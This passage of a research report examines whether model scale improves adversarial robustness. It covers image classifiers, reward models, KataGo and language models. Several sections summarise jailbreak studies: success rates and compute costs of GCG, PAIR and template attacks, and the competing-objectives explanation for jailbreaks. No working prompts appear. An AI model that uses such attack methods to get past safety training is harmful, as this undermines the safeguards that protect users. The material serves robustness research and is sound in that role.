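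Each cell below gives the share of harmful requests answered within ten steps, followed by the trillions of arithmetic operations needed for half of them to succeed. Unlike Howe and colleagues, these researchers count every request, including any the model would have answered without an attack.

| Model size | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99%, 20.0 | 99%, 15.5 | 99%, 8.2 |
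| 3 billion | 81%, 173.7 | 97%, 33.9 | 98%, 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 73%, 399.7 | 97%, 38.9 | 94%, 22.8 |

GCG needed 20 times as many resources to attack the largest model as the smallest, while JailBroken needed only 2.8 times as many. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size strongly protects against resource-intensive attacks, but that larger models are nearly as exposed as smaller ones to attacks that need few resources.

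I would discount the 20-fold figure, though. A single GCG step runs the model under attack about 130 times, so the compute it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. The largest model here is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so attacking it would take about 15 times as much compute even if it were just as easy to fool. Most of the 20-fold increase therefore comes from running a bigger model. The success rates are better evidence of resistance, since they are measured by attack steps rather than compute. GCG's success rate fell by 26 points with size, while PAIR's fell by 2 and JailBroken's by 5.

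Against the 7-billion-parameter model, the templates reached the halfway mark with about a seventeenth of the computation GCG needed, and they don't require access to the model's parameters. A sensible attacker would therefore be least likely to choose GCG, the attack against which size made the most difference.

These tests go only up to 7 billion parameters and ten steps, and they include no attacks designed around a specific defence. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and the researchers warn that it mislabels both harmful and harmless answers. All three models are safety-trained, so the tests compare equally defended models and don't cover undefended ones.

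### Reward models that peak in the middle

Failure is easier to define for reward models, which are language models that score how good an answer is. Developers use the scores to train chatbots. A reward model fails if it scores a bad answer above a good one, so nobody has to judge whether an output is harmful.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong family of reward models trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse answers. As far as they knew, nobody had trained these models against attacks. In the main test, an attack edits the worse answer for up to 512 steps, stopping if it outscores the better one. The edits can be typing errors, token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients (HotFlip), or plausible word changes suggested by another language model.

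To compare models of different ability fairly, the researchers also discarded every prompt that any evaluated model got wrong before the attack, so all models faced the same 100 prompts.

| Model size | Typing errors | HotFlip | Plausible word changes | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

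The 3-billion-parameter model was the hardest to fool with all three kinds of edit. Robustness rose from 1 to 3 billion parameters, then fell almost back to its original level at 8 billion. Testing only the two smaller models would have suggested that robustness grows with size.

The last column reports a different test, in which the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted any increase in score as a failure. The rates are low but rise with model size, and the largest model failed about four times as often as the smallest.

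The comparison covers only three models, and they differ in more than size. The two smaller ones started from Llama 3.2 and the largest from Llama 3.1, which may partly explain the dip at the middle size. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a dependable benefit from size, especially since these models were trained on far more preference data than the other reward models in the study.

Tamber and colleagues also give a good reason to distrust low success rates from short attacks. They trained a search model to resist typing errors, and a weak version of the attack then beat it only 9% of the time. A stronger version, which searched more widely and ran for four times as many steps, succeeded 78% of the time. That model was defended, but the same caution applies to the IMDB result, where the attack had only ten steps.

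### Tests that grow easier as models improve

Scores on some published robustness tests rise steadily with general ability, which can give the impression that scale is solving the problem. Ren and colleagues measured this correlation for several robustness tests across their 26 chat models. A positive correlation means that more capable models did better, and the researchers treat anything under 40% as low. Their ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

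| Test | What it contains | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions written to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions altered to fool earlier models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Disguises that people wrote for harmful requests | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |
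| GCG | Harmful requests with computed endings | −28.4% |

The first three tests were built to attack earlier models. ANLI and AdvGLUE targeted models such as BERT, a language model from 2018, and AdvGLUE++ targeted early open chat models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. For later models the questions are merely difficult, and more capable models do better on difficult questions. Ren and colleagues found that scores on AdvGLUE's original questions, before anyone altered them, had a 61.7% correlation with ability, so the alterations added almost nothing that ability didn't already explain. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist new attacks.

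I don't think the negative figures prove that more capable models are easier to jailbreak. The 26 models come from different developers with different safety training, and the correlations between robustness and training computation are even weaker, at −9.2% for GCG. A weak model may also look safe because it can't write a competent answer to a harmful request. Ren and colleagues used jailbreaks prepared in advance rather than searching for new ones against each model, which probably understates how vulnerable some of them are. The figures do rule out a simple pattern in which jailbreaks become less effective as models get more capable.

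### Why the usual image test can't settle it

The usual test for image classifiers is too harsh to show how size affects models without adversarial training. An ordinary classifier can score 0% on it, as the one Salvatore and colleagues examined did. When a small classifier and a larger one both score 0%, the larger one may still be somewhat harder to fool.

In the earlier cat-and-truck example, changing every colour value by 4.2/255 was enough to flip the answer. If a larger model kept its images 1.5 times as far from the boundary, the attacker would need 6.3/255. That would be a real improvement, but both models would still fail at the standard limit of 8/255. To see the difference, a researcher would have to lower the limit until the attack succeeded only some of the time, much as Howe and colleagues did with attack steps.

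Ren and colleagues also have image results, but all 63 of their classifiers had undergone adversarial training, so the results aren't direct evidence about undefended models. Among these classifiers, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of −41.8% with robustness to an attack at 8/255, so the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs. It seems to matter a lot that nobody altered those photographs to cause errors.

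### Superhuman and still beatable

The Go program KataGo, which plays better than any human, is a test of whether skill brings robustness. In *Adversarial policies beat superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained the opponent mentioned earlier, which nearly always beats KataGo. Human amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won against KataGo by steering it into positions that it misjudged.

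*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three later defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Most of the new attacks still exploited how the program judges groups of stones that form a ring.

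KataGo usually trained against versions of itself, and a copy of a program is unlikely to search for that program's blind spots, even though training against an opponent playing to win should make Go a favourable case for robustness. The experiments do not compare KataGo at different sizes, so they do not show whether a much larger network would do better.

### How strong the claim can be

Without adversarial training, larger models sometimes become more robust, but not reliably. The IMDB classifiers became much more robust with size, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers became somewhat more robust on two tasks. The argument about competence and motivation requires only that scale doesn't reliably improve robustness.

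It is still a substantial claim, because ordinary accuracy followed quite a different pattern in the same experiments. On all six Pythia tasks, the largest model was at least as accurate as the smallest. A developer who knew only that a model was bigger could have predicted that it would do the task at least as well, but not whether it would be harder to attack. On part of the Spam range, a guess that the bigger model was harder to attack would have been wrong.

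On IMDB, robustness roughly followed the forecasting rule for a competence, so vulnerability to attack is not one uniform kind of failure. The reason errors shrink on one task but not another must be more specific than a lack of ability. These results come from fairly small models. The largest undefended one in these studies had 14 billion parameters, so any claim about the trend beyond that size, optimistic or pessimistic, is an extrapolation.

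## Where scale does help: natural changes of input and human-like errors

Scale helps most clearly with natural distribution shifts, which are changes in the inputs that nobody chose in order to cause errors. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner, a wildlife camera is moved to another forest, or fog rolls in. The model may do worse because the new images differ from its training images, but nobody has searched for images it gets wrong.

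Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define natural shifts more narrowly. They call a shift natural only if the photographs are unmodified, so fog added by a computer counts as synthetic. The comparison with attacks depends instead on whether someone searched for an input that would make the model fail, and nobody did that with computer-generated fog.

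### Accuracy beyond what one would expect

More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so a high score on those images may only show that a model is good in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy one would predict from its score on ordinary images:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

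Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary images and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted ones. The function β (beta) predicts acc₂ from acc₁, using a line fitted to models that had no special training for robustness.

Suppose image classifiers typically get 69% of shifted images right if they get 80% of ordinary ones right, and 63% if they get 75%. Model A scores 80% and 69%, so its effective robustness is zero. Model B scores 75% and 67%, which is 4 points above the typical 63%, so its effective robustness is 4 points. But if a developer had turned A into B by special training, that training would have lowered accuracy on shifted images by 2 points. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, and they want a useful method to score above zero on both measures.

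"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 classifiers trained for ImageNet. Their accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second test set collected in much the same way. Most methods meant to improve robustness did not raise accuracy on the new set beyond what this relationship predicted. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Another model, trained on 300 times the usual number of images, showed no such improvement.

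Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* to see how general the pattern was. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a straight-line fit to accuracy on the original test set explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newer version, once the accuracy scale was stretched near 0% and 100%. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line, but not off it.

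A larger model gets more shifted images right, by about as much as its higher ordinary accuracy would suggest. Its effective robustness is therefore about zero, but its users still benefit. This fits the forecasting rule for competences, unlike the Pythia classifiers' resistance to attack, which could not be predicted from their size.

The linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data does not always hold. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

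### CLIP and the role of the data

The best-known departure from the line is CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images and their captions. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a written description of each class. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP used this way shrank the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels.

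Later work suggested that CLIP's robustness came from its training data. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that versions trained on large web collections were robust to natural shifts, while a version trained on ImageNet photographs with captions was not. Fine-tuning the web-trained versions on ImageNet reduced their robustness but did not remove it. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that outside natural shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models.

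### Thirty-six models and six kinds of alteration

A broader and more recent measurement comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They compared 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Each model had to classify ImageNet pictures with six kinds of alteration:

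- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent circles laid over the image, similar to the patterns in some captchas
- semi-transparent polygons in various arrangements
- objects cut out and pasted onto black or noisy backgrounds
- nineteen corruptions, such as blur, noise and snow, at five strengths
- paintings, sketches, embroidery and other renditions of the objects.

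The researchers call all six "attacks", but they did not optimise any of them against the model they were testing. The circles and polygons are borderline cases because they are meant to fool classifiers, but every image gets the same pattern.

Averaged over the six kinds, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 for every tenfold increase in parameters. By this fit, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower the rate from about 36% to 23%.

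These two figures overlap because larger models usually get more data. The correlation between model size and dataset size in this sample was 0.59, so a fit on data alone includes some of the effect of model size. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with a gain of only 0.5. They still think the separate figures are useful, since nobody trains a huge model on a tiny dataset. But the 3.2 points are not an estimate of what a developer would gain by adding data to a model of fixed size.

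The effect of size is easier to see in the DINOv2 models, because all four were trained on the same 142 million images. The table shows the average attack success rate for four of the six kinds of alteration.

| Parameters | Colour changes | Circles | Polygons | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 4.9% | 60.2% | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| 87 million | 3.2% | 41.9% | 21.9% | 16.0% |
| 306 million | 2.0% | 21.2% | 10.9% | 10.7% |
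| 1.1 billion | 1.9% | 13.4% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

A 50-fold increase in parameters cut the circles' success rate by more than three quarters, a much steadier gain than language models made when attackers computed a new ending for each text.

Data quality seems to matter more than quantity. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest average rate of all 36 models, 10.3%, and two models trained on about 155 times as many images had slightly higher averages. PaliGemma, the model with the most parameters and the most data, averaged at least 24%, even if its rates on the corruptions and renditions are counted as zero. For the same number of images, models trained on web-crawled data had rates about 7 points higher than the others. By the fitted lines, they would need roughly 30 times as much data to close that gap.

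Zimmerli and colleagues, though, inferred data quality from which models did well instead of measuring it directly, and they name the lack of standard dataset documentation as a limitation. DINOv2 also differs from its competitors in how it was trained. The evidence is better for the claim that well-chosen images beat more images. Their wider conclusion, that quality, architecture and training objectives matter more than raw scale, has weaker support because the number of parameters also mattered a lot.

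They also tested six people on 25 images at each of four strengths of a polygon pattern. Without the pattern, the people and all the models scored above 99%. At the strongest setting, the people scored 93.3%, an 87-million-parameter DINOv2 model 86.5%, a CLIP model 69.1% and an ordinary ResNet-50 (a common older network) 26.2%. A ResNet-50 with the same number of parameters but extra training on a similar pattern scored 87.2%.

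Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people consistently outperformed every model, but their figures don't quite support this. At the weakest setting, the DINOv2 model scored 99.3% and people scored 97.3%. Each setting had only 150 human answers, so a 2-point difference amounts to three answers, and even the 7-point human lead at the strongest setting amounts to about ten.

### Why rare errors can still be close

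Zimmerli and colleagues left attacks that use a model's gradients to future work, so their trend doesn't cover the attacks that can reduce an ordinary classifier's robust accuracy to zero. A calculation shows how a model could get much better at handling altered images and remain almost as easy to fool deliberately.

Suppose we make many copies of one photograph and add random noise to every colour value of each copy. If the noise follows a bell curve and the boundary between the right answer and a wrong one is flat near the photograph, the share of copies that end up on the wrong side determines how far away the boundary is. The table gives that distance as a percentage of the noise's typical length, meaning its total size across all colour values.

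| Noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the boundary, CIFAR-10 | Distance to the boundary, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3% | 0.33% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.2% | 0.60% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.7% | 0.96% |
| 1 in a million | 8.6% | 1.2% |

Cutting a model's error rate on noisy images from one in a hundred to one in a million only about doubles the distance an attacker has to cover. On CIFAR-10, even if a model misclassifies just one in a million noisy copies of an image, changing the image by less than a tenth of the noise's length can still cause an error. As in the cat-and-truck example, random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker's changes add up.

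The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie no further from an error than the distance in the table, whatever the shape of the region where the model errs. Errors can therefore be close to most inputs even when they are so rare that a test on random samples almost never finds one.

This calculation concerns noise around a single photograph, so it doesn't directly describe a new camera or a painted cat. It also predicts slow improvement, because the distance grows as the error rate falls. Larger models may well be a little harder to attack, but the difference may be too small to show at a fixed limit such as 8/255.

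Taori and colleagues took frames from videos and scored each model on the worst frame among about 20 neighbouring ones, which look nearly the same to a person. This test falls between natural changes and attacks, because the frames are unaltered but picking the worst one is a small search. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another, though they were usually no more accurate in absolute terms than ordinary models. On ImageNetV2, which involves no such search, a model's resistance to attack had almost no correlation with its effective robustness (−0.05).

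### Do larger models make human-like mistakes?

People are much harder to fool with small changes to an image than classifiers are. If larger models came to see images as people do, their errors under attack might become more human-like. Researchers track this with two measures.

Shape bias measures how far a classifier relies on shape rather than texture. The test pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. The score is the share of "cat" answers among all answers that name either the cat or the elephant. People score 0.96, while ordinary classifiers mostly go by texture. The score excludes all other answers, so a model can score well while getting most of the pictures wrong.

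Error consistency is a stricter measure, which measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than they would by chance. If each is right on 80% of images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The best models matched or beat human accuracy on most of the sets, and the amount of training data made the biggest difference. But on 12 of the 17 sets, the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

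Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that ViT-22B, an image model more than five times as large as any earlier one of its kind, reached record agreement with people on shape and texture. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) compared ViT-22B with a CLIP model that has about a billion parameters.

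| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, images blurred first | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

ViT-22B was more accurate than people and had a much higher shape bias than CLIP, but its errors were no more human-like. Blurring CLIP's input images, without retraining the model, improved error consistency more than using 22 times as many parameters. Wolff and colleagues attribute this to the human eye and early visual processing, which also lose fine detail when an image appears only briefly. Much of the apparent difference between human and machine vision on this test may therefore come from differences in the detail available to each.

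Scale also cannot raise error consistency indefinitely. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible score on the benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible score falls to zero, because a model that makes hardly any errors cannot share many with people.

### Whether the resemblance survives an attack

Neither measure gives any guarantee about attacks, because both use only a model's answers to a fixed set of images. Two models could give identical answers to all of them even if a tiny change to any of the images could cause an error in only one of the models.

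The nearest thing to an experimental test comes from the study by Geirhos and colleagues, which included five ResNet-50 models given adversarial training of different strengths. Stronger training led to a higher shape bias, so resistance to attack came with one human-like trait. But the same models became less human-like in another respect, as they coped worse with random distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

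The blurred CLIP model raises the opposite question, whether a model with human-level shape bias also resists attack. For the linear classifier at the beginning of this report, blurring the image is equivalent to smoothing the weights, so the classifier stays linear. If the signs of the original weights are random, an attacker who knows about the blur can still move the score about 44 times as far as random noise does, compared with 55 times without the blur. Blurring may help somewhat, since it removes less from photographs than from fine-grained attacks, but the attacker keeps the main advantage.

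A direct test would rank models by their error consistency with humans and measure the smallest change that fools each one. Geirhos and colleagues tested only images that nobody had attacked. If the more human-like models needed clearly larger changes at equal accuracy, that would be a reason to expect scale to help indirectly, though the ViT-22B results suggest that size alone does not produce such models.

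## Whether adversarial errors come from a wrong specification of the task

One could deny the second premise, that errors on adversarial examples are failures of competence, by blaming the specification of the task. On this view, a model can fail by doing exactly what its training rewarded, if the training rewarded the wrong thing. The images, labels and loss function used to train an image classifier reward it for matching the labels as often as possible, but they don't specify which features of an image it may use or which changes to an image must not affect its answer.

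Suppose a printer always puts slightly more ink on the correct options of a multiple-choice exam. A student who notices this will pass every exam from that printer without learning the subject, but will fail as soon as someone changes the ink. Practicing on more exams from the same printer would only make the student better at spotting the extra ink.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

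The best-known version of this thesis comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call any function that turns an image into a number a feature, so "how furry the picture looks" is one. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, they sort features by two tests:

$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]>0\qquad\quad \text{robustly useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

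Here f(x) is the feature's value for image x and y is the label. The first average is positive if the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. The second is positive if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst change the threat model allows. For a non-robust feature, only the first average is positive. Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, because its loss depends only on how well the features predict the label.

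A made-up example shows why training would pick up non-robust features. Suppose an image has one strong feature, whose average agreement with the label is 0.8, and 400 faint ones that average 0.1 each. Within each class the features are independent and normally distributed, and each has an overall variance of 1. The attacker can push every feature by 0.2 towards the wrong answer.

| Features the classifier uses | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
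|---|---|---|
| The strong one only | 91% | 84% |
| The 400 faint ones only | 98% | 2% |
| All 401, weighted for the highest accuracy | 99% | 13% |

Training for accuracy alone leads to the result in the last row. The faint features add up as the small pixel changes did in the cat-and-truck example, but here they also raise ordinary accuracy by 8 points. A developer who prefers the result in the first row has to change the training objective.

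### Training on images with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in four steps.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They picked a wrong class for each training image and altered the image slightly until the classifier chose that class.
3. They replaced the correct label with the wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat".
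4. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary test images with correct labels.

If the alterations were only quirks of the first classifier, the second one should have learned nothing about real cats. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10% right, the new classifier got 63.3% right when the researchers picked the wrong classes at random, compared with 95.3% after training on the original set. In a harder version, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so that all dogs were labelled "cat". Anything a person can see in those images then points to the wrong answer on the test, but the new classifier still got 43.7% right. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random wrong labels and 64.4% in the harder version.

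The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to classify new, unaltered photographs. An attacker who changes those patterns is changing evidence that the classifier was right to use, given its training. This also helps to explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that such shared errors are hard to reconcile with the view that neural networks are like hastily written programs, since different hasty programs are unlikely to have the same bug. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and attacks on the original classifier most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those images.

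In a companion experiment, the researchers removed the fragile patterns by building new training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained classifier used. With standard training on these images, a network resisted attacks fairly well, which suggested that the vulnerability came more from the data than from the training method.

### Replies and later tests

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commentators were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling result.

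Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the altered images also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a simple classifier on the relabelled images using only ten features that he could prove were robust. On the random-label version it got 23.5% right, about a quarter of the original experiment's gain over guessing, and more elaborate robust features might explain more. On the fixed-label version it got 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the original experiment's 43.7% result on that version is the more reliable one.

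Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that do not rely on useful features by searching for image changes that fooled one network but left ten similar networks unaffected. These changes worked 98.6% of the time on the target network and 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one, whereas a standard attack carried over 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new classifier got only 2.5% of ordinary test images right, against 23.7% with the standard attack. So one network can have some weaknesses that come from useful features and others that do not, and the attacker's method determines which kind it exploits.

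Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed. They had not meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature, only that fixing the bugs would not be enough. The difference matters for larger models because better models might well lose weaknesses that come from overfitting or too little data, but training for accuracy does not remove patterns that improve it.

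*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on how useful these patterns are. Li and colleagues trained networks on the same kinds of images, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that do not use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They then compared each network's accuracy with the accuracy the same method reached on normal CIFAR-10 images. The worst of the four methods kept 79% of that accuracy with images built from robust features, but only 31% with images built from non-robust features. The non-robust features worked well only when the network learned from labels, so Li and colleagues describe them as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

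That weakens the claim that the patterns are a basic property of photographs, but it fits the specification thesis, because the loss function is part of the specification. Li and colleagues also tested the companion experiment with stronger attacks and found much less robustness than Ilyas and colleagues had reported, so cleaning up the data alone is probably not enough to make a model robust.

### Ignoring changes that do matter

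A model can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when the correct answer has changed. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could alter the content that determines the class of almost any image in MNIST or ImageNet without changing the network's internal activity. They call this excessive invariance and attribute it partly to the standard loss function, which trains a network to find enough evidence to pick the right label but not to use the remaining evidence.

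These altered images are not adversarial examples, but the usual defense against adversarial examples can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than undefended ones to miss a change that altered the correct label.

Suppose doctors call a growth large if it measures 10 mm or more, and a developer trains a model to keep its answer whenever the measurement changes by up to 2 mm. Because a 9 mm growth is small, the model must answer "small" for any measurement from 7 to 11 mm. Because an 11 mm growth is large, it must also answer "large" for any measurement from 9 to 13 mm. These requirements conflict between 9 and 11 mm, and whichever one the model follows, it will ignore a change that a doctor would care about.

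Adversarial training adds a missing requirement to the specification, namely that no change within the limit may affect the answer. If the limit is too wide, the model learns a wrong requirement. This supports the specification thesis, since the errors change in the direction expected from the new requirement.

### When the data allow several answers

Non-robust features are a case where the specification rewards the wrong solution. A task can also be underspecified, meaning that the specification rewards a good solution and a bad one equally. For example, two classifiers may fit the training data and score the same on ordinary test images, although one is easy to attack and the other isn't. Details of the training procedure then determine which one results.

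Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task of this kind. Many classifiers solve it perfectly, and at least one of them is also perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss finds a fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds a robust one. In this task robustness does not reduce accuracy, unlike in the example with 401 features.

Nakkiran gives a similar example in which a network has to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network would have been robust if he had stopped after one pass through the data.

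The network therefore learned the right boundary early and lost it with further training. To fit the wrong labels, it had to bend the boundary around individual images, which brought the boundary close to all the other images. A larger network could also fit the wrong labels, so size alone gives no reason to expect a better result.

### How many images count as a cat

An ordinary training set labels only real photographs, which are a tiny part of all possible images. Most possible images look like television static. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no "none of these" option, so it must assign every one of them to one of its ten classes, such as cat or truck. Salvatore and colleagues measured the size of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class, and they think this size explains adversarial examples.

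They started from random static and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% sure that it was looking at, say, a cat. After repeating this many times, they measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied:

$$d=\frac{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\dots+\lambda_D^2}$$

D is the number of values in an image, and each λ (lambda) is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, d is 20² / 20, or 20. If they vary equally in all 3,072 directions, d is 3,072.

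| Network | Values per image | Dimension of the network's set | Dimension of real photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, larger images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

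A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave about 20 dimensions for real CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary classifier's set.

The more dimensions the set has, the closer it tends to be to a given image. The squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so two random images of CIFAR-10 size, with 3,072 values each, are at a squared distance of about 3,072 / 6, or 512. If a set extends without limit in d directions, we can move within it to cancel the difference in those directions, and only the remaining directions add to the distance. The squared distance is about 509 with 20 dimensions and 2 with 3,060. Real sets are limited in every direction, so Salvatore and colleagues simulated sets shaped like stretched spheres. The squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose. If the "cat" set extends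 in nearly all directions, then every picture of a dog is fairly close to something that the network calls a cat.

The simulation explains why more dimensions bring the set closer, but not why the set comes close enough for a faint change to reach it. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3, far less than 50.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks that varied in robustness. In the more robust networks, the sets had fewer dimensions and lay further from random images. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. In the most robust networks, a few of the images built from static looked like a horse, a dog or a deer.

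The correlation does not show that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training, the main way to make a classifier robust, could both shrink the sets and push them further away without either effect causing the other. There is also a problem with the measurement, because each search starts from random static that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, the search has to change the static only a little, so the final images will still vary in nearly all directions. A fragile network would then score close to 3,072 whatever had made it fragile.

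One network in the study also fits the theory poorly. Its robust accuracy was 43.21%, but its sets had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions depending on the class, so moderate robustness evidently does not require small sets. The decisive experiment would be to train a network to have smaller sets, without showing it any attacks, and see whether its robust accuracy rises. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.

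The CLIP results are more relevant to scale. CLIP was trained on much more data, and on captions instead of fixed labels, but its sets were almost as large as the ordinary classifier's, so these changes did not solve the problem. However, the set for a meaningless string of letters was as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues also required a match score of 0.6, while real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description. These sets therefore contain few, if any, real photographs, and they may reveal more about how high the score can be pushed than about how CLIP represents a bedroom.

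### Two gaps in the training of chatbots

Chatbots have a longer specification than image classifiers, since developers train them to continue text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* attributes jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, both of which are gaps in this specification.

Competing objectives are a problem in the loss function. One well-known recipe for training chatbots trains a model to be safe, but also penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour and rewards it for predicting ordinary text. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it would go against these other goals. A larger model gets better at balancing the goals, but the trade-off between them stays the same. *Jailbroken* therefore predicts that scale will not help with this problem, and suggests that developers may have to build human values into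 the first stage of training.

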